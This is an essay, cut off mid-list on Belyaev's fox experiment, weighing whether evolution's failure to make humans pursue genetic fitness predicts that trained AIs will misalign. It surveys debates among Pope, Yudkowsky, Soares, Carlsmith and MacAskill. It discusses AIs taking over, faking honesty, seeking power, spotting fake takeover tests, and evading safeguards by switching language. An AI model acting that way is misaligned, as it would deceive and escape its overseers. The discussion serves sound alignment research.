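Birth rates reflect what people do rather than what they say they would choose in a thought experiment, and they seem at first to show that people do not pursue genetic fitness. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women have about 2.3 children on average worldwide, down from about five in the 1960s, and that more than half of all countries are below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population steady. South Korea's average that year was about 0.75.

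Low fertility doesn't prove that people are failing to maximize their fitness, though. Birds often lay fewer eggs than they could, because chicks in a crowded nest starve. Perhaps modern parents who have two children and pay for their education similarly end up with more grandchildren than if they had had five.

In 1995, Hillard Kaplan and colleagues tested the idea that small families maximize fitness, using data on 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Men with more children had more grandchildren, and those with the largest families had the most. If the idea were right, men with a moderate number of children would have had the most grandchildren. Children from large families got less education and earned less, so parents face a trade-off between how many children they have and how well those children do. But the children's lower earnings didn't reduce their own fertility by nearly enough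 to make a small family the better strategy.

A small family would find it hard to produce as many grandchildren as a large one. Suppose one couple has two children and another has four. If those four have two children each, the larger family produces eight grandchildren. The smaller family's two children would need to have four each to match that.

The New Mexican study stopped at grandchildren, and an advantage from having few children could take longer to appear. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson therefore studied four generations in 2012, using records of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and of their descendants. Descendants of people who had few children did better socially and economically, especially if the family was already well off, but they did not have more children. The researchers concluded that small families make sense as a way to raise children who can compete for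 status and income, but not as a way to maximize long-term fitness.

These studies count only a person's own descendants, and a childless aunt could in theory make up the difference by helping her siblings raise more children. But by Hamilton's rule, she would need more than two extra nieces or nephews for each child she gave up, and in countries where the average woman has 1.5 children, very few people have siblings with that many children. The studies are also observational and cover two rich societies, so they don't rule out that some people somewhere have the number of children that maximizes their fitness. They do, however, make it very unlikely that people in modern low-fertility societies increase their fitness by having fewer children.

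Sperm donation is even harder to reconcile with the idea that people pursue genetic fitness. dynomight mentions a Dutch man who donated so often that he may have 1,000 biological children. Donation is by far the most effective modern way for a man to spread his genes, and it requires almost nothing of him per child. Clinics and laws limit how much anyone can donate, and there wouldn't be enough recipients if every man tried. But if men cared mainly about fitness, they would compete fiercely for the chance to donate, and most never think about it.

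The newness of the concept explains why people don't pursue inclusive fitness itself, but not why they don't pursue something close to it. Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance dates from the 1860s and Hamilton's measure from the 1960s, so nobody could have wanted to maximize inclusive fitness before then. But people have presumably understood what a grandchild is for as long as they have had language. Having as many surviving grandchildren as possible is a far better approximation to fitness than a taste for sugar and a wish to be admired, yet most people don't organize their lives around it.

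### Contraception is a weaker example than it looks

Kaj Sotala points out in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* that sex alone was never enough for reproduction, because a human infant dies unless somebody looks after it for years. Some hunter-gatherer societies practise infanticide, and neglect is enough to kill a newborn, so parents have always been able to have sex without raising the resulting children. If they raised them anyway, it was partly because they wanted to. Sotala therefore rejects the popular version of the argument, in which people only ever wanted sex, and sex led to babies until contraception prevented it.

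The desire for children hasn't gone away. Sotala cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any, so the other 78% had children or wanted them. People also freeze eggs, go through years of fertility treatment and adopt at great expense. Sotala argues that selection gave people many desires, including one for children, and a complicated way of weighing them that responds to culture and circumstances. He thinks modern circumstances have changed the weights, but he sees no sign that people have started to pursue anything outside the original set.

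Anyone who tells the story about condoms should mention that most people who use them also want children at some point. But this doesn't show that people pursue fitness. Someone who wants two children, has them and then stops is satisfying an evolved desire, but with far fewer children than would spread their genes fastest.

### Is a population of eight billion a success?

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, argues that humans are an alignment success because there are so many of us. He accuses Soares of criticizing a detail of the design while ignoring our reproductive success. He also argues that if intelligence regularly destroyed the link between minds and reproduction, we should find traces of earlier species that built cities and then died out because their intelligence led them to stop breeding. Archaeologists have found none. He adds that some people plainly do try to spread their genes,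 such as the aristocrats who for centuries planned marriages to extend their bloodlines.

Natural selection makes a gene more common when its carriers out-reproduce their rivals, even if the total population falls. Suppose a new gene gives its carriers 0.1 more surviving offspring than their neighbours, but each copy in the population slightly lowers everyone's number of surviving offspring. While the gene is rare, carriers average 2.1 offspring and the others 2.0. Once nearly everyone has it, carriers average 1.8 and the others 1.7. Carriers out-reproduce the others throughout, so the gene spreads even though it makes the species shrink.

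Something like this happens in nature. Sotala takes an example from a textbook on evolution, in which some fruit bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. Trees get more light than the bushes around them, so they replace the bushes. But growing a trunk takes resources, and once the trees are all shading each other, they produce less fruit than the bushes did. By favouring trees at every stage, selection has reduced the average number of offspring.

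So selection doesn't favour large populations, though it sometimes produces them. Cannell's critics object that he picked an impressive outcome and then called it the goal, a method that would make any search count as successful.

The absence of ruins is also weak evidence. We know of only one species with advanced technology, and effective contraception has been widespread for just a few generations. Cannell also acknowledges the problem that nobody would be here to discuss the question if human ancestors had become so intelligent that they stopped reproducing.

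Cannell is right that the genes selection was spreading are still abundant, even though the people who carry them are mostly indifferent to spreading them. If human interests did equally well in a world run by AIs, many people would be relieved. But this outcome depends on power being spread among a great many people whose different aims partly cancel out, and most of whom like children at least a little. Cannell accepts that the comparison does not hold if one AI suddenly takes over. He likens that case to a medieval person gaining control of the world by magic, and estimates a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by genetic fitness. He acknowledges that this leaves a high risk of disaster.

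### Status as a goal that held up

A different kind of optimism is based on what selection did instil in people, rather than on fitness. Eli Tyre, in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, starts from the fact that people everywhere want the respect of others. What earns status varies enormously, from success in war in one group to citations from other scientists in another. People work out what counts where they live, and may then follow a plan for decades to get it, in careers unlike anything in the ancestral environment. Technology has separated sex from reproduction, but it doesn't seem to have separated the desire for status from its goal in the same way.

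The post drew a lot of criticism, and Tyre later called it badly written and restated the point more narrowly. He had believed that evolution could instil only desires for things close to the senses, such as a sweet taste or smooth skin. If so, it could never have made anyone want something as abstract as fitness, and its failure to do so would be unsurprising. The desire for status seems to refute this. A man may still find a woman attractive after learning that she is infertile, which suggests that he desires the visible signs of fertility rather than fertility itself. Status, by contrast, has no fixed list of signs, and people seek it even on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face.

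Critics replied that Tyre might be choosing the target after the fact, since "social status" may just be our name for whatever people turned out to seek. One noted that grooming confers status in some primates, but that learning this had not made him want to be groomed. Steven Byrnes proposed that the brain contains a reward that responds when other people, especially admired ones, feel good or bad about us, and that this response starts with in-person encounters and spreads to similar situations, including online ones. He thinks this works for certain social aims because "I am happy" and "you are happy" share a concept, and that evolution couldn't use the same mechanism for an arbitrary concept like genetic fitness. He also expects the reward to diverge from status as we normally understand it, for example if people become addicted to flattering digital friends.

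dynomight tried to meet the objection about targets by choosing the goals in advance. He took a list of seven from a 2010 paper in psychology, all of them connected with reproduction in the ancestral environment, and scored how strongly modern people still pursue each one. Status got 10 out of 10, avoiding hunger and cold 9.5, parenting 7 and having friends and family 6. The average was 8.2. He made the numbers up, as he says, so they record one person's impression. He concludes that evolution did well at making people care about these goals and badly at choosing goals that would still add up to fitness in a modern environment.

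That seems a fair reading of the status example too. The example shows that selection can produce a mind that pursues an abstract aim intelligently in a world very unlike the one that shaped it. This is evidence against the strongest form of pessimism, which holds that proxies always fail when circumstances change. But nobody had specified beforehand that humans should want status. An AI developer would need the goal they chose to survive the change, and a different goal that survived by luck would be of little use to them. Tyre agrees that evolution did not succeed at aligning people to fitness and that his example doesn't show alignment to be easy.

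### Half a billion years of animals

Evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller begins his argument about 540 million years ago, when animals first evolved complex brains. A brain that learns from rewards is a risk to the genes that build it. Genes can't perceive or plan, and they change only over generations, while a brain reacts within a second. If the brain finds the wrong things rewarding, learning will reinforce behavior that gets the animal killed. Yet animals mostly eat, avoid predators, find mates and care for their young. Miller infers that selection has largely solved this problem in millions of species.

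He illustrates the process with a computer simulation that David Ackley and Michael Littman published in 1991. Each simulated creature had one neural network that chose actions and another that evaluated its situation. Simulated genes fixed the evaluation network for life, and its output trained the action network. In the early generations, most creatures had terrible evaluation networks and learned to do suicidal things, such as running toward predators. After many generations of selection, the survivors' evaluation networks identified food and danger well enough for learning to help.

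Miller draws caution from this record as well as hope. The animals we see descend from the successes, which came after failures on an immense scale. He doubts that humanity can tolerate even a few failures with AI. Byrnes disagrees with this inference because evolution solves every problem by trial and error, whether or not an engineer would find it hard. The number of dead animals is therefore weak evidence of how difficult the problem is.

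For the argument about humans, a more important difficulty is that nearly all of those animals lacked the ability to invent new ways of triggering their rewards, which is what causes the trouble. A zebra can't invent a way to enjoy grass without digesting it. Its rewards work because it lives much as its ancestors did and has few other ways of obtaining them. Humans can look for whatever triggers a reward most easily, tell each other about it and build a factory to produce it. A good record among zebras is weak evidence of what happens after a mind gains that ability, the situation that worries Soares.

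Miller offers two reasons why no animal evolved to pursue fitness directly. One is again the delay, since many invertebrates die before they see any offspring. He also thinks that a brain with one central measure of success would be easy for other animals to exploit and for the animal itself to fool, so a collection of separate drives worked better. Tyre similarly suggests that in the ancestral environment, a status-seeker with a sex drive would have left more descendants than someone trying to maximize fitness.

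If they are right, it's a little misleading to say that selection failed to make people want fitness. Selection favoured reproducing, and other desires led to more of that than wanting fitness would have. But this makes the example more worrying in one respect, because the mind that performs best in training can be one that doesn't care at all about the measure of its performance.

### Can evolution fail if it has no goal?

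Some critics think all talk of success and failure here is confused, because evolution doesn't want anything. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes treating an organism as an agent from treating natural selection itself as one, under a name like "Mother Nature". He thinks the first can be justified when an organism's traits work together toward a common end, but he is much more sceptical of the second. People who say evolution "tried" to make us maximize fitness and we disobeyed are treating natural selection as an agent.

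Soares agrees that evolution can't want anything. He doesn't find this reassuring, because an AI might likewise decide that humans aren't coherent enough to have clear wishes. The argument only needs a measure that determined which variants spread, and natural selection has one even if it has no goal. Similarly, if a manufacturer selects thermostats by price, we can ask whether the thermostats care about price, whatever the manufacturer hopes to achieve.

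Sotala objects, more subtly, that fitness isn't a single thing. When soot from factories darkened English cities, birds found pale moths more easily and dark ones became common. When the air cleared, pale moths came back. Selection favoured fitness in both periods, since whatever gets selected has the higher fitness by definition, but the trait it favoured changed. For Sotala, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and the traits it actually favoured in humans were ones such as caring about one's children. He says that people, judged against those traits, have stayed on target rather well.

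One reader answered that winning at Go also requires different moves on different boards, yet we can still say that developers trained AlphaGo to win. Sotala replied that AlphaGo was always rewarded for the same thing and could aim at it from the beginning, whereas selection gave people a mixture of motives, mostly connected only indirectly with having descendants. Sotala thereby concedes a good deal to the original argument. If one counts only the traits that selection built, then of course people have them. The example was interesting because a single quantity explains why those traits spread, yet people who learn about that quantity are indifferent to it.

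A confusion about the word "gene" makes people seem more misaligned than they are. The word can mean a stretch of DNA or a unit of inheritance, the thing that makes offspring resemble their parents. Copies of DNA count for selection only if they lead to new individuals with the inherited traits, but some people who make the argument assume that selection rewards making as many copies of the molecule as possible. If that were so, it would be puzzling that animals don't keep several spare copies of their genome in every cell, which would take few resources, and that human red blood cells discard their nucleus and the DNA in it. A critic of the evolution argument concluded in 2026 that people are partly aligned with selection, since most of us want there to be future people who resemble us.

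The point about molecules is correct and answers the complaint that nobody feels loyal to their DNA, but it doesn't help much with the rest. Selection still favours one person's heritable traits over the alternatives that other people carry, and a general wish for humanity to continue doesn't distinguish between them. A childless woman who hopes there will be people in a thousand years is not promoting her own traits over her neighbour's. The same critic suggests that a stronger drive to reproduce might have left fewer people alive today, because people with other interests built the agriculture and industry that feed everyone. This may well be true of the species, but large families in 1990s Albuquerque still produced more grandchildren than small ones.

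### If selection had more time

The mismatch between what people want and what increases their genetic fitness may be temporary. People have known about natural selection for less than two centuries, and humans have had very little time to adapt genetically to contraception. Desires that lead to fewer descendants should become rarer, as long as they are partly heritable and nothing else changes.

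In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith imagines natural selection continuing for a very long time, with technology frozen, now that people understand how it acts on them. He describes three kinds of people that might result. The first would value genetic fitness for its own sake. The second would value something very close to it, such as having as many children as possible, without thinking about fitness at all. The third would have some other long-term aim, and would have many descendants to gain the power to pursue it. People today are most like the second kind, but what they value tracks fitness so loosely that most could easily have more children than they do.

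Carlsmith doesn't claim to know whether selection would favor people who want as many children as possible as an end in itself or people who want them as a means to other long-term aims. People already value children and a flourishing family line, so a small shift in their desires might be enough to make them want as many children as possible. But many long-term aims would also give someone a reason to raise a large family, if numbers brought power. He finds it plausible that ideological groups with long horizons would come to dominate, and notes that several of the groups closest to maximizing their fertility today seem to be of this sort. He also warns that the comparison with AI is rough, because selection acts on genomes and not directly on values, and because ideas spread between people differently from genes.

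In light of the thought experiment, present-day birth rates show people partway through adjusting to an environment that changed far faster than genes can. Given enough time, selection might close most of the gap. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky says that a billion more years might produce true fitness maximizers. He mentions a science-fiction novel about a species that had gone a long way in that direction, and is glad that humans haven't.

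More selection would guarantee only more births, not a desire for genetic fitness. Someone who wants children for their own sake and someone who wants soldiers for a cause may both have ten children, and selection favors them equally until the cause no longer needs soldiers. Even heavy selection against contraception might produce only a strong dislike of condoms.

### How much nearly everyone accepts

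Sotala came to think that people were drawing two different arguments from the example of evolution. The stronger argument is that, judging by humans, an AI will by default diverge catastrophically far from what its makers intended. The weaker one is only that its behaviour may diverge by some unknown amount. He rejects the stronger argument but has no objection to the weaker one.

Part of Sotala's case against the stronger argument is that behaviour can change completely while the motives behind it stay recognisable. For almost all of history nobody tried to eradicate a disease, and then, in an evolutionary instant, people wiped out smallpox. An observer might have thought that humans had acquired a new drive. A critic of Sotala's used this example to show how suddenly old drives can lead to new actions, and warned that AIs could surprise us in the same way. Sotala replied that ancient people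 would have cheered if told about a group of sorcerers who destroyed a plague for ever. If an AI's values generalised like that, we might be happy with the result. The two disagree about how far a mind can go before those who shaped it would stop approving, and human history contains examples that support each view.

None of these objections refutes the weaker argument that selecting minds for some result need not produce a mind that wants that result. Even the critic who complained about the confusion between molecules and traits accepts this. Such selection does not prevent a mind from wanting the result, however. Among eight billion people, someone has almost certainly read Hamilton, understood the equations and decided to have as many descendants as possible.

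## How far natural selection resembles the training of an AI

The fifth claim in the argument from evolution, that AI developers also shape minds by a measure, is true, but natural selection and AI training apply their measures in very different ways. A talent scout and a coach both shape a football team by how well people play. Natural selection is more like the scout, who picks among players as they come, while AI training is more like the coach, who works on the players the team already has.

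A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge amount of human text, a stage called pretraining. After each batch of text, a procedure called gradient descent works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have improved the predictions, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. Later stages use rewards, such as for answers that human raters like, but they adjust the same weights. In natural selection, variants arise by random mutation, so no such calculation guides the changes.

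| Feature | Natural selection on human ancestors | Training a language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What changes | Genomes, which then guide the growth of brains | The network's own weights |
| Where changes come from | Random mutation and recombination | A calculated nudge to every weight |
| Who chooses the data and rewards | Nobody | The developers |
| Whether the learner has a concept of the target | No, because nobody had defined inclusive fitness before the 1960s | Mostly yes, from human text |
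| Correction midway | None during a lifetime | Developers can test, inspect and retrain |

Optimists and pessimists both accept most of these differences. They disagree about which ones affect whether an AI will want what its developers intended.

### How much information gets through

A genome can specify very little about a brain. In their published chatroom conversation, Alexander and Yudkowsky discuss an estimate that Yudkowsky worked out for Scott Alexander, a blogger and psychiatrist:

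- The human genome has about 3 billion DNA letters. Each is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the total is 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.
- If 90% of that is junk, 75 megabytes are left.
- If a tenth of the remainder deals with wiring the brain, that leaves 7.5 megabytes.

Both percentages are guesses, but the conclusion hardly depends on them. An adult brain has around 100 trillion connections, so 7.5 megabytes is one bit for every 1.7 million connections. Even if the entire genome specified brain wiring, there would be only one bit for every 17,000. Most of what an adult brain contains therefore has to come from experience.

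AI training has far more room to store what it learns than natural selection does. Gradient descent directly adjusts a model's weights, and Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, has about 405 billion of them. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than 100,000 times Yudkowsky's figure for brain wiring. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, says that selection could learn only a handful of bits per generation, and that gradient descent can learn more from a thousand batches of text than selection records in a thousand generations.

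Developers have much more room to specify what they want than natural selection had, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes it harder to get real honesty and friendship from an AI. Human ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends. A small genome had no room for a complete guide to when faking friendship is safe, and people had to seem honest long before they were clever enough to lie well. Genes that made someone a real friend were a simple way to make them look like one. Gradient descent depends less on that shortcut because it can train a model to store an enormous number of conversational patterns. It could teach the model what a friend would say in each kind of situation without making it care about anyone.

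Yudkowsky and Soares's argument shows that AI training could produce a collection of separate pretences, but not that it will. They accept that gradient descent also favours simpler solutions, though less strongly than natural selection does. Pope sees no particular reason to expect either process to find simpler solutions than the other. If honest answers score well across millions of varied questions, being honest may be the simplest way to give them. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, people became trustworthy partly because the size of the genome limited natural selection, and AI training has no such limit. In that case, anyone who cites the size of the genome to dismiss evolution as a warning also has less reason to be reassured by the existence of trustworthy people.

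### Separate training runs

Selection acted on people's values only indirectly, through the genomes that set up each brain's learning and inborn rewards. Pope's 2022 essay *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* argues from this that if we already know a person's learning machinery, rewards and surroundings, knowing how selection produced the machinery and rewards doesn't help us predict what that person will value.

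Pope therefore thinks that AI training should be compared with a human lifetime. In both cases a signal acts directly on the thing that does the thinking, and that thing has vastly more adjustable parts than a genome. People are also easier to study, because there are billions of them learning right now, whereas our species evolved once, under conditions that nobody can observe. Pope wrote that about 60% of his evidence on how a mind's values relate to its training came from human learning, 4% from evolution and the rest from elsewhere. He later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning. (Billions of people with nearly the same inborn rewards aren't billions of independent trials, but they are still more varied than a single species' history.)

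In the standard account, evolution trained people on the savannah, and their behaviour went wrong when they moved to a world of sweets and condoms, much as an AI might behave well in the laboratory and badly after release. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that nobody made this move, because people alive today have been learning in the modern world since birth. A child who eats ice cream today gets an inborn reward and learns to seek out more, while a child with the same genome 50,000 years ago never tasted ice cream, so never learned to want it. The two children are separate training runs of one design on different data, so we should expect them to differ more than a single trained mind would across two settings.

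Pope advises against rewarding an AI for things you don't want it to do. He doesn't think this is easy, since the reward often comes from another trained network whose makers don't know exactly what behaviour it rewards.

Pope's objection works against one common use of the example, which is to show what happens when a finished mind meets a new situation, as when an AI that learned to seek red doors finds blue ones. Evolution still shows that a design that led to many descendants in one environment can lead to far fewer in another. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that the objection is hardly comforting, because if what a new learner comes to value depends so heavily on its data and conditions, developers who train each new model on new data with new methods should expect surprises.

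Another reply is to compare natural selection with the whole field of AI research. Researchers try out designs and reward schemes and keep those that work, so each training run corresponds to a lifetime. In this version of the analogy, the worry is that a trained mind's values may differ from what earns it reward, from what its designers wanted, or both.

Pope prefers to compare AI training to how people learn within their lifetimes, but this comparison contains the first gap, between what is rewarded and what the learner comes to value. Most people wouldn't press a button that would stimulate their brain's reward circuits as much as possible but kill a member of their family. Rewards helped teach them to love their families, but they love their families more than the rewards. Pope counts this as a kind of inner misalignment and says he isn't arguing that inner alignment is easy. He is reassured,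 though, that the resulting values are so recognisable. For example, a person who grew up loving dogs probably wouldn't use great power to rid the world of them.

Neither evolution nor learning within a human lifetime produced a mind that simply wants the signal that trained it. But learning within a lifetime suggests that a mind will want things fairly close to what it found rewarding. That is a more hopeful precedent for AI than evolution, as long as developers can choose rewards that lead to values they would be happy with.

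### The role of culture

Pope's 2023 essay is mainly about the speed of human progress. In Soares's "sharp left turn", an AI's abilities jump suddenly and its good behaviour doesn't last. Humans seem to be a precedent for such a jump, since they went from stone tools to spacecraft in very little evolutionary time. Pope thinks one peculiarity of evolution explains the human jump.

Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain makes two learning updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, so one brain makes roughly 1.2 billion updates for each step of natural selection. Unlike most animals, humans pass on some of what they learn. Pope calculates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

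This comparison is loose because it treats half a second of one person's brain activity as equal to a round of selection, which acts on a whole population. Pope thinks a brain update is probably more effective than a round of selection. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, culture would still be about a hundred times faster.

AI training has no comparable reserve of wasted learning. Developers spend most of their computing power on one large training run, rather than on millions of small ones that they then delete. Pope says that to repeat evolution's failure for the same reasons, a developer would have to:

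1. deliberately create an obvious second learning process inside the AI, with a training signal that doesn't mention human values;
2. give this inner process billions of times more optimization power than the outer one that created it;
3. let it run freely, without supervision, limits or intervention.

In humans, the inner process is the brain. Pope compares a developer who did all this to a carmaker that uses landmines as hubcaps, and whose explosions hold no lessons for other carmakers.

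Mowshowitz thinks these conditions are much stricter than they need to be. Nobody has to create the inner process deliberately. It needs to be better than the outer process at whatever matters, but not billions of times better. The outer process can still be operating, as long as it is too weak. Selection has always acted against cultures that discourage having children, such as monastic communities, which stayed small partly for that reason, but it has less control now that culture changes so much faster than genes.

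Some readers have asked whether AIs that reason at length before answering already nearly meet Pope's conditions, because so much of their thinking happens between updates. One reply was that developers can train directly on the content of that reasoning, whereas selection could never act on an animal's individual thoughts. The model also keeps its weights from one problem to the next, along with whatever they contain about human values.

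Pope thinks that if we understand why human abilities took off, and the reason doesn't apply to AI, there is no point in mentioning evolution when forecasting AI progress. Mowshowitz answers that this standard would rule out nearly every historical comparison. He imagines a history in which civilization developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness. Anyone worried about AI would have found that history encouraging, he argues, so the actual history must be at least slightly discouraging. This reasoning about probability is sound, but it doesn't determine how discouraged to be. Treating evolution as a few percent of one's evidence, as Pope did in 2022, could be about right.

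The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit doubts that anyone understands why human abilities took off. Animals already had ways to pass on what they learned, such as teaching and imitation. In parts of the monkey cortex, about 10% of the neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit finds it suspicious that monkeys gained so little from copying their elders if copying was so useful and they already had the neurons for it. He suggests that human abilities may have taken off when culture became a second evolutionary process, with ideas spreading and competing in human brains. Modern humans' talent for learning from each other may be a result of this. He compares the opposite view, that the talent came first and gave rise to culture, to explaining the origin of dogs by saying that the ancestors of chihuahuas were unusually loyal.

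A reader replied that imitation is far weaker than language, because it doesn't convey why something works. On this view, Pope needs to claim only that animals don't build on what earlier generations learned, which is mostly true. Another reader pointed out that farming set off a second acceleration long after humans had culture, which Pope's explanation doesn't obviously cover.

The dispute matters for predicting how suddenly AI could improve. Pope thinks a rapid takeoff is possible if AIs do AI research or gather their own training data, though he expects it to be less abrupt than the takeoff of human culture. But people could have failed to want genetic fitness however quickly culture took off, so the dispute is little help in predicting what a trained mind will want.

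### Knowing a concept and caring about it

Selection can favour a trait only if some individuals have more of it than others. In his 2022 essay, Pope points out that no early human had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so nobody could value it more than their neighbours did, and selection could not make people want it. He quotes a related argument from Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper. Early humans could not have inferred that DNA existed from anything they saw or heard, so they would have needed an inborn model of DNA and of everything that affected its spread, all of which would have had to fit into the genome.

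Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), notes that AIs, by contrast, learn concepts like honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness early, through pretraining on human text. Later training can then attach motivation to concepts the AI already has. Carlsmith thinks this makes these concepts more likely to shape the AI's motivations.

The obvious answer is that one can know a concept without caring about it. A good con artist, for example, understands honesty very well. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that one needn't be drunk to predict what drunk people will say. Carlsmith accepts this, and claims only that having the concept early improves the odds. In a talk in December 2025, he still found it plausible that current methods produce AIs with quite alien motives, partly because AIs are built and think so differently from people.

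Early humans could have wanted as many grandchildren as possible, but selection didn't make that most people's main aim. The lack of a concept of genetic fitness therefore can't fully explain why most people don't mainly aim to maximize it. One participant in the debate said that imagining a couple of grandchildren felt nicer than imagining none, but imagining a hundred felt worse.

The same person suggested several reasons why selection might not have produced a stronger desire. Planning for grandchildren may have taken too much thought, or been too hard for our ancestors. Selection tends to reuse existing drives, and there may have been no simple genetic change that strengthened this desire. The last obstacle is probably smaller for an AI, because gradient descent adjusts the same weights that store its concepts. The others could still apply to some extent. An AI that learned many useful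 habits early might keep them instead of a single overall aim, much as people have kept their appetites.

Some concepts are harder to learn from text than honesty is. A reader asked Pope how an AI would come to value doing what is right, when even philosophers disagree about what that means. Human writing contains many conflicting ideas of what is right, so an AI could know them all and still value one that its developers reject.

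### Choosing the lessons and checking the results

Natural selection gave human ancestors very sparse feedback. It depended only on how many copies of their genes survived, whatever motives produced them, so many different mixtures of drives could succeed. In Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, an optimist called Simplicia argues that AI developers can supply billions of examples of the response they want and arrange the training environment in fine detail, which leaves much less room for strange drives.

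Her opponent, Doomimir, uses evolution much as *AGI Ruin* does, to argue against the idea that training a mind on a reward makes it pursue that reward. Simplicia also rejects the idea, calling it "really dumb", but she thinks designers can still learn to predict what a particular kind of training will produce. For instance, a network trained on a certain type of arithmetic problem can learn a general method that also works on new problems.

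Doomimir accepts the arithmetic example but won't generalize from it. If a computer searches for the shortest program that does this arithmetic correctly on every number up to a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros), he expects that program to work on larger numbers too. He attributes this to the particular task and search method, and doesn't think it follows that training an AI to act kindly will make it kind. Simplicia agrees that the answer depends on the details, so she would rather study neural networks than evolution.

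Doomimir's main point is that a good training score (low loss) doesn't determine which goal an AI learns. This is the best general defence of the argument from evolution, because none of the differences between natural selection and gradient descent refute it. But for the same reason, the point doesn't depend on evolution, and the AI that learned to seek red doors illustrates it equally well. Dense feedback reduces the number of goals that fit the training data, but it can't rule out goals that differ only in situations the training never covered.

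Developers can also use foresight. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich respond to a separate argument that competition will give AIs the instincts of evolved animals, such as drives for self-preservation and dominance. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. People choosing among AIs can favour docility, as breeders of domestic animals do.

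The philosopher William MacAskill made foresight central to his criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. He objected that evolution wasn't trying to make creatures that would pursue fitness in unfamiliar environments, but AI developers will try to make AIs that behave as intended in unfamiliar situations. Developers can test an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave. They can shape a single mind in fine detail during training and, to a limited extent, look inside it with interpretability tools. They can also train it not to want power or copies of itself, whereas evolution strongly selected for such desires.

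Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had misread the chapter. According to Gillen, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution, along with examples from AI, to show that the link between training and preferences is complicated even within one training run. This supports only the conclusion that alignment isn't trivial. Their much stronger conclusion needs further premises, such as that some complications are hard to spot, hard to fix, or appear only after an AI has reflected on its values or built new AIs. Gillen sees MacAskill's list as at most a reply to those premises. He thinks the book's many examples of odd AI behaviour show that current methods of detecting and fixing problems aren't good enough.

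Another reader thought this was unfair to MacAskill, because the book doesn't carefully distinguish one training run from the whole process of developing an AI, and few people would read it as Gillen did. Gillen stood by his reading but softened the title of his post.

Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, gives a similar account of the book's argument in *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He says evolution illustrates that the link between what a process trains for and what a mind ends up wanting is "complex and contingent by default". He then makes the argument without evolution, saying that training for success tends to produce many internal drives that happen to balance out in training. He adds that current AIs show signs of such conflicting drives, and that companies' fixes tend to hide the problem without removing its cause. For example, he says, safeguards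 that researchers painstakingly build fail when users switch to Portuguese.

MacAskill answered that none of this makes an AI takeover overwhelmingly likely. He has estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1% to 10%, depending on the exact definition.

Gillen and Bensinger are right that MacAskill's list doesn't refute the modest point about training and goals. But once they use evolution only to make that point, they can't also use it to predict that developers will fail. That prediction then depends on how well people can find and fix problems in AIs, and natural selection provides no evidence about this because it involves no attempt to find or fix problems.

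Testing also has a limit that MacAskill's list doesn't remove. A participant in the same discussion asked how anyone would test what a person would do as emperor of the galaxy. The person being tested wouldn't believe the scenario. An AI might likewise recognize a fake opportunity to take over, and developers can't safely offer it a real one.

### Which differences matter

Three of the differences weaken the argument from evolution. AIs can have a concept of what their developers want, developers can give much denser feedback than selection did, and developers can correct a mind while it is still learning. Selection's failure to make people want fitness is therefore a poor basis for predicting how far an AI's goals will stray from what its developers want.

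Neural networks' greater capacity than the genome may make alignment harder, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a small genome favoured real honesty over skilful pretence. Natural selection also refined inborn rewards over half a billion years, through the deaths of countless animals, while AI developers have had only a few years and may be unable to risk many failures with a very capable system.

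Evolution's lack of intentions is neutral, since developers' intentions help only if they lead to better signals, tests or corrections. Pope's figure of 1.2 billion updates is mostly neutral too, since it concerns how fast abilities grow. His point about separate training runs refutes a bad version of the argument, in which a finished mind moves from the savannah to the city, but doesn't affect the general point about training scores and goals.

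## Selective breeding: shaping a mind toward a chosen end

Natural selection produced people who mostly don't pursue genetic fitness, but nobody was checking whether they did. Animal breeders decide which traits they want, such as calmness in a horse or fetching in a dog. They control how the animals live, check them for those traits, and choose which ones have offspring. Several critics of the argument from evolution think breeding is the closer comparison for AI training, because developers also choose the data and rewards, test the results, and drop models that misbehave.

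Breeding also resembles AI training in a way that learning within a human lifetime doesn't, because a breeder can stop cruel animals from reproducing, just as a developer can stop rewarding cruelty. Some people enjoy humiliating others, and no parent can remove that inborn reward from a child's brain. In other respects breeding is as crude as natural selection, since breeders have to wait for useful variants to turn up and can change a brain only through the genome.

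### Foxes selected for tameness

The best-known experiment in breeding for temperament began in 1959 in Novosibirsk, Siberia. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev wanted to know whether selecting animals only for friendliness to people would also produce the floppy ears, patchy coats and curled tails that are common in domestic animals. He started with 30 male silver foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. His colleague Lyudmila Trut continued the work after his death. Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, describes the selection rule:

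1. When a pup is a month old, an experimenter offers it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The experimenter repeats the test every month until the pup is six or seven months old.
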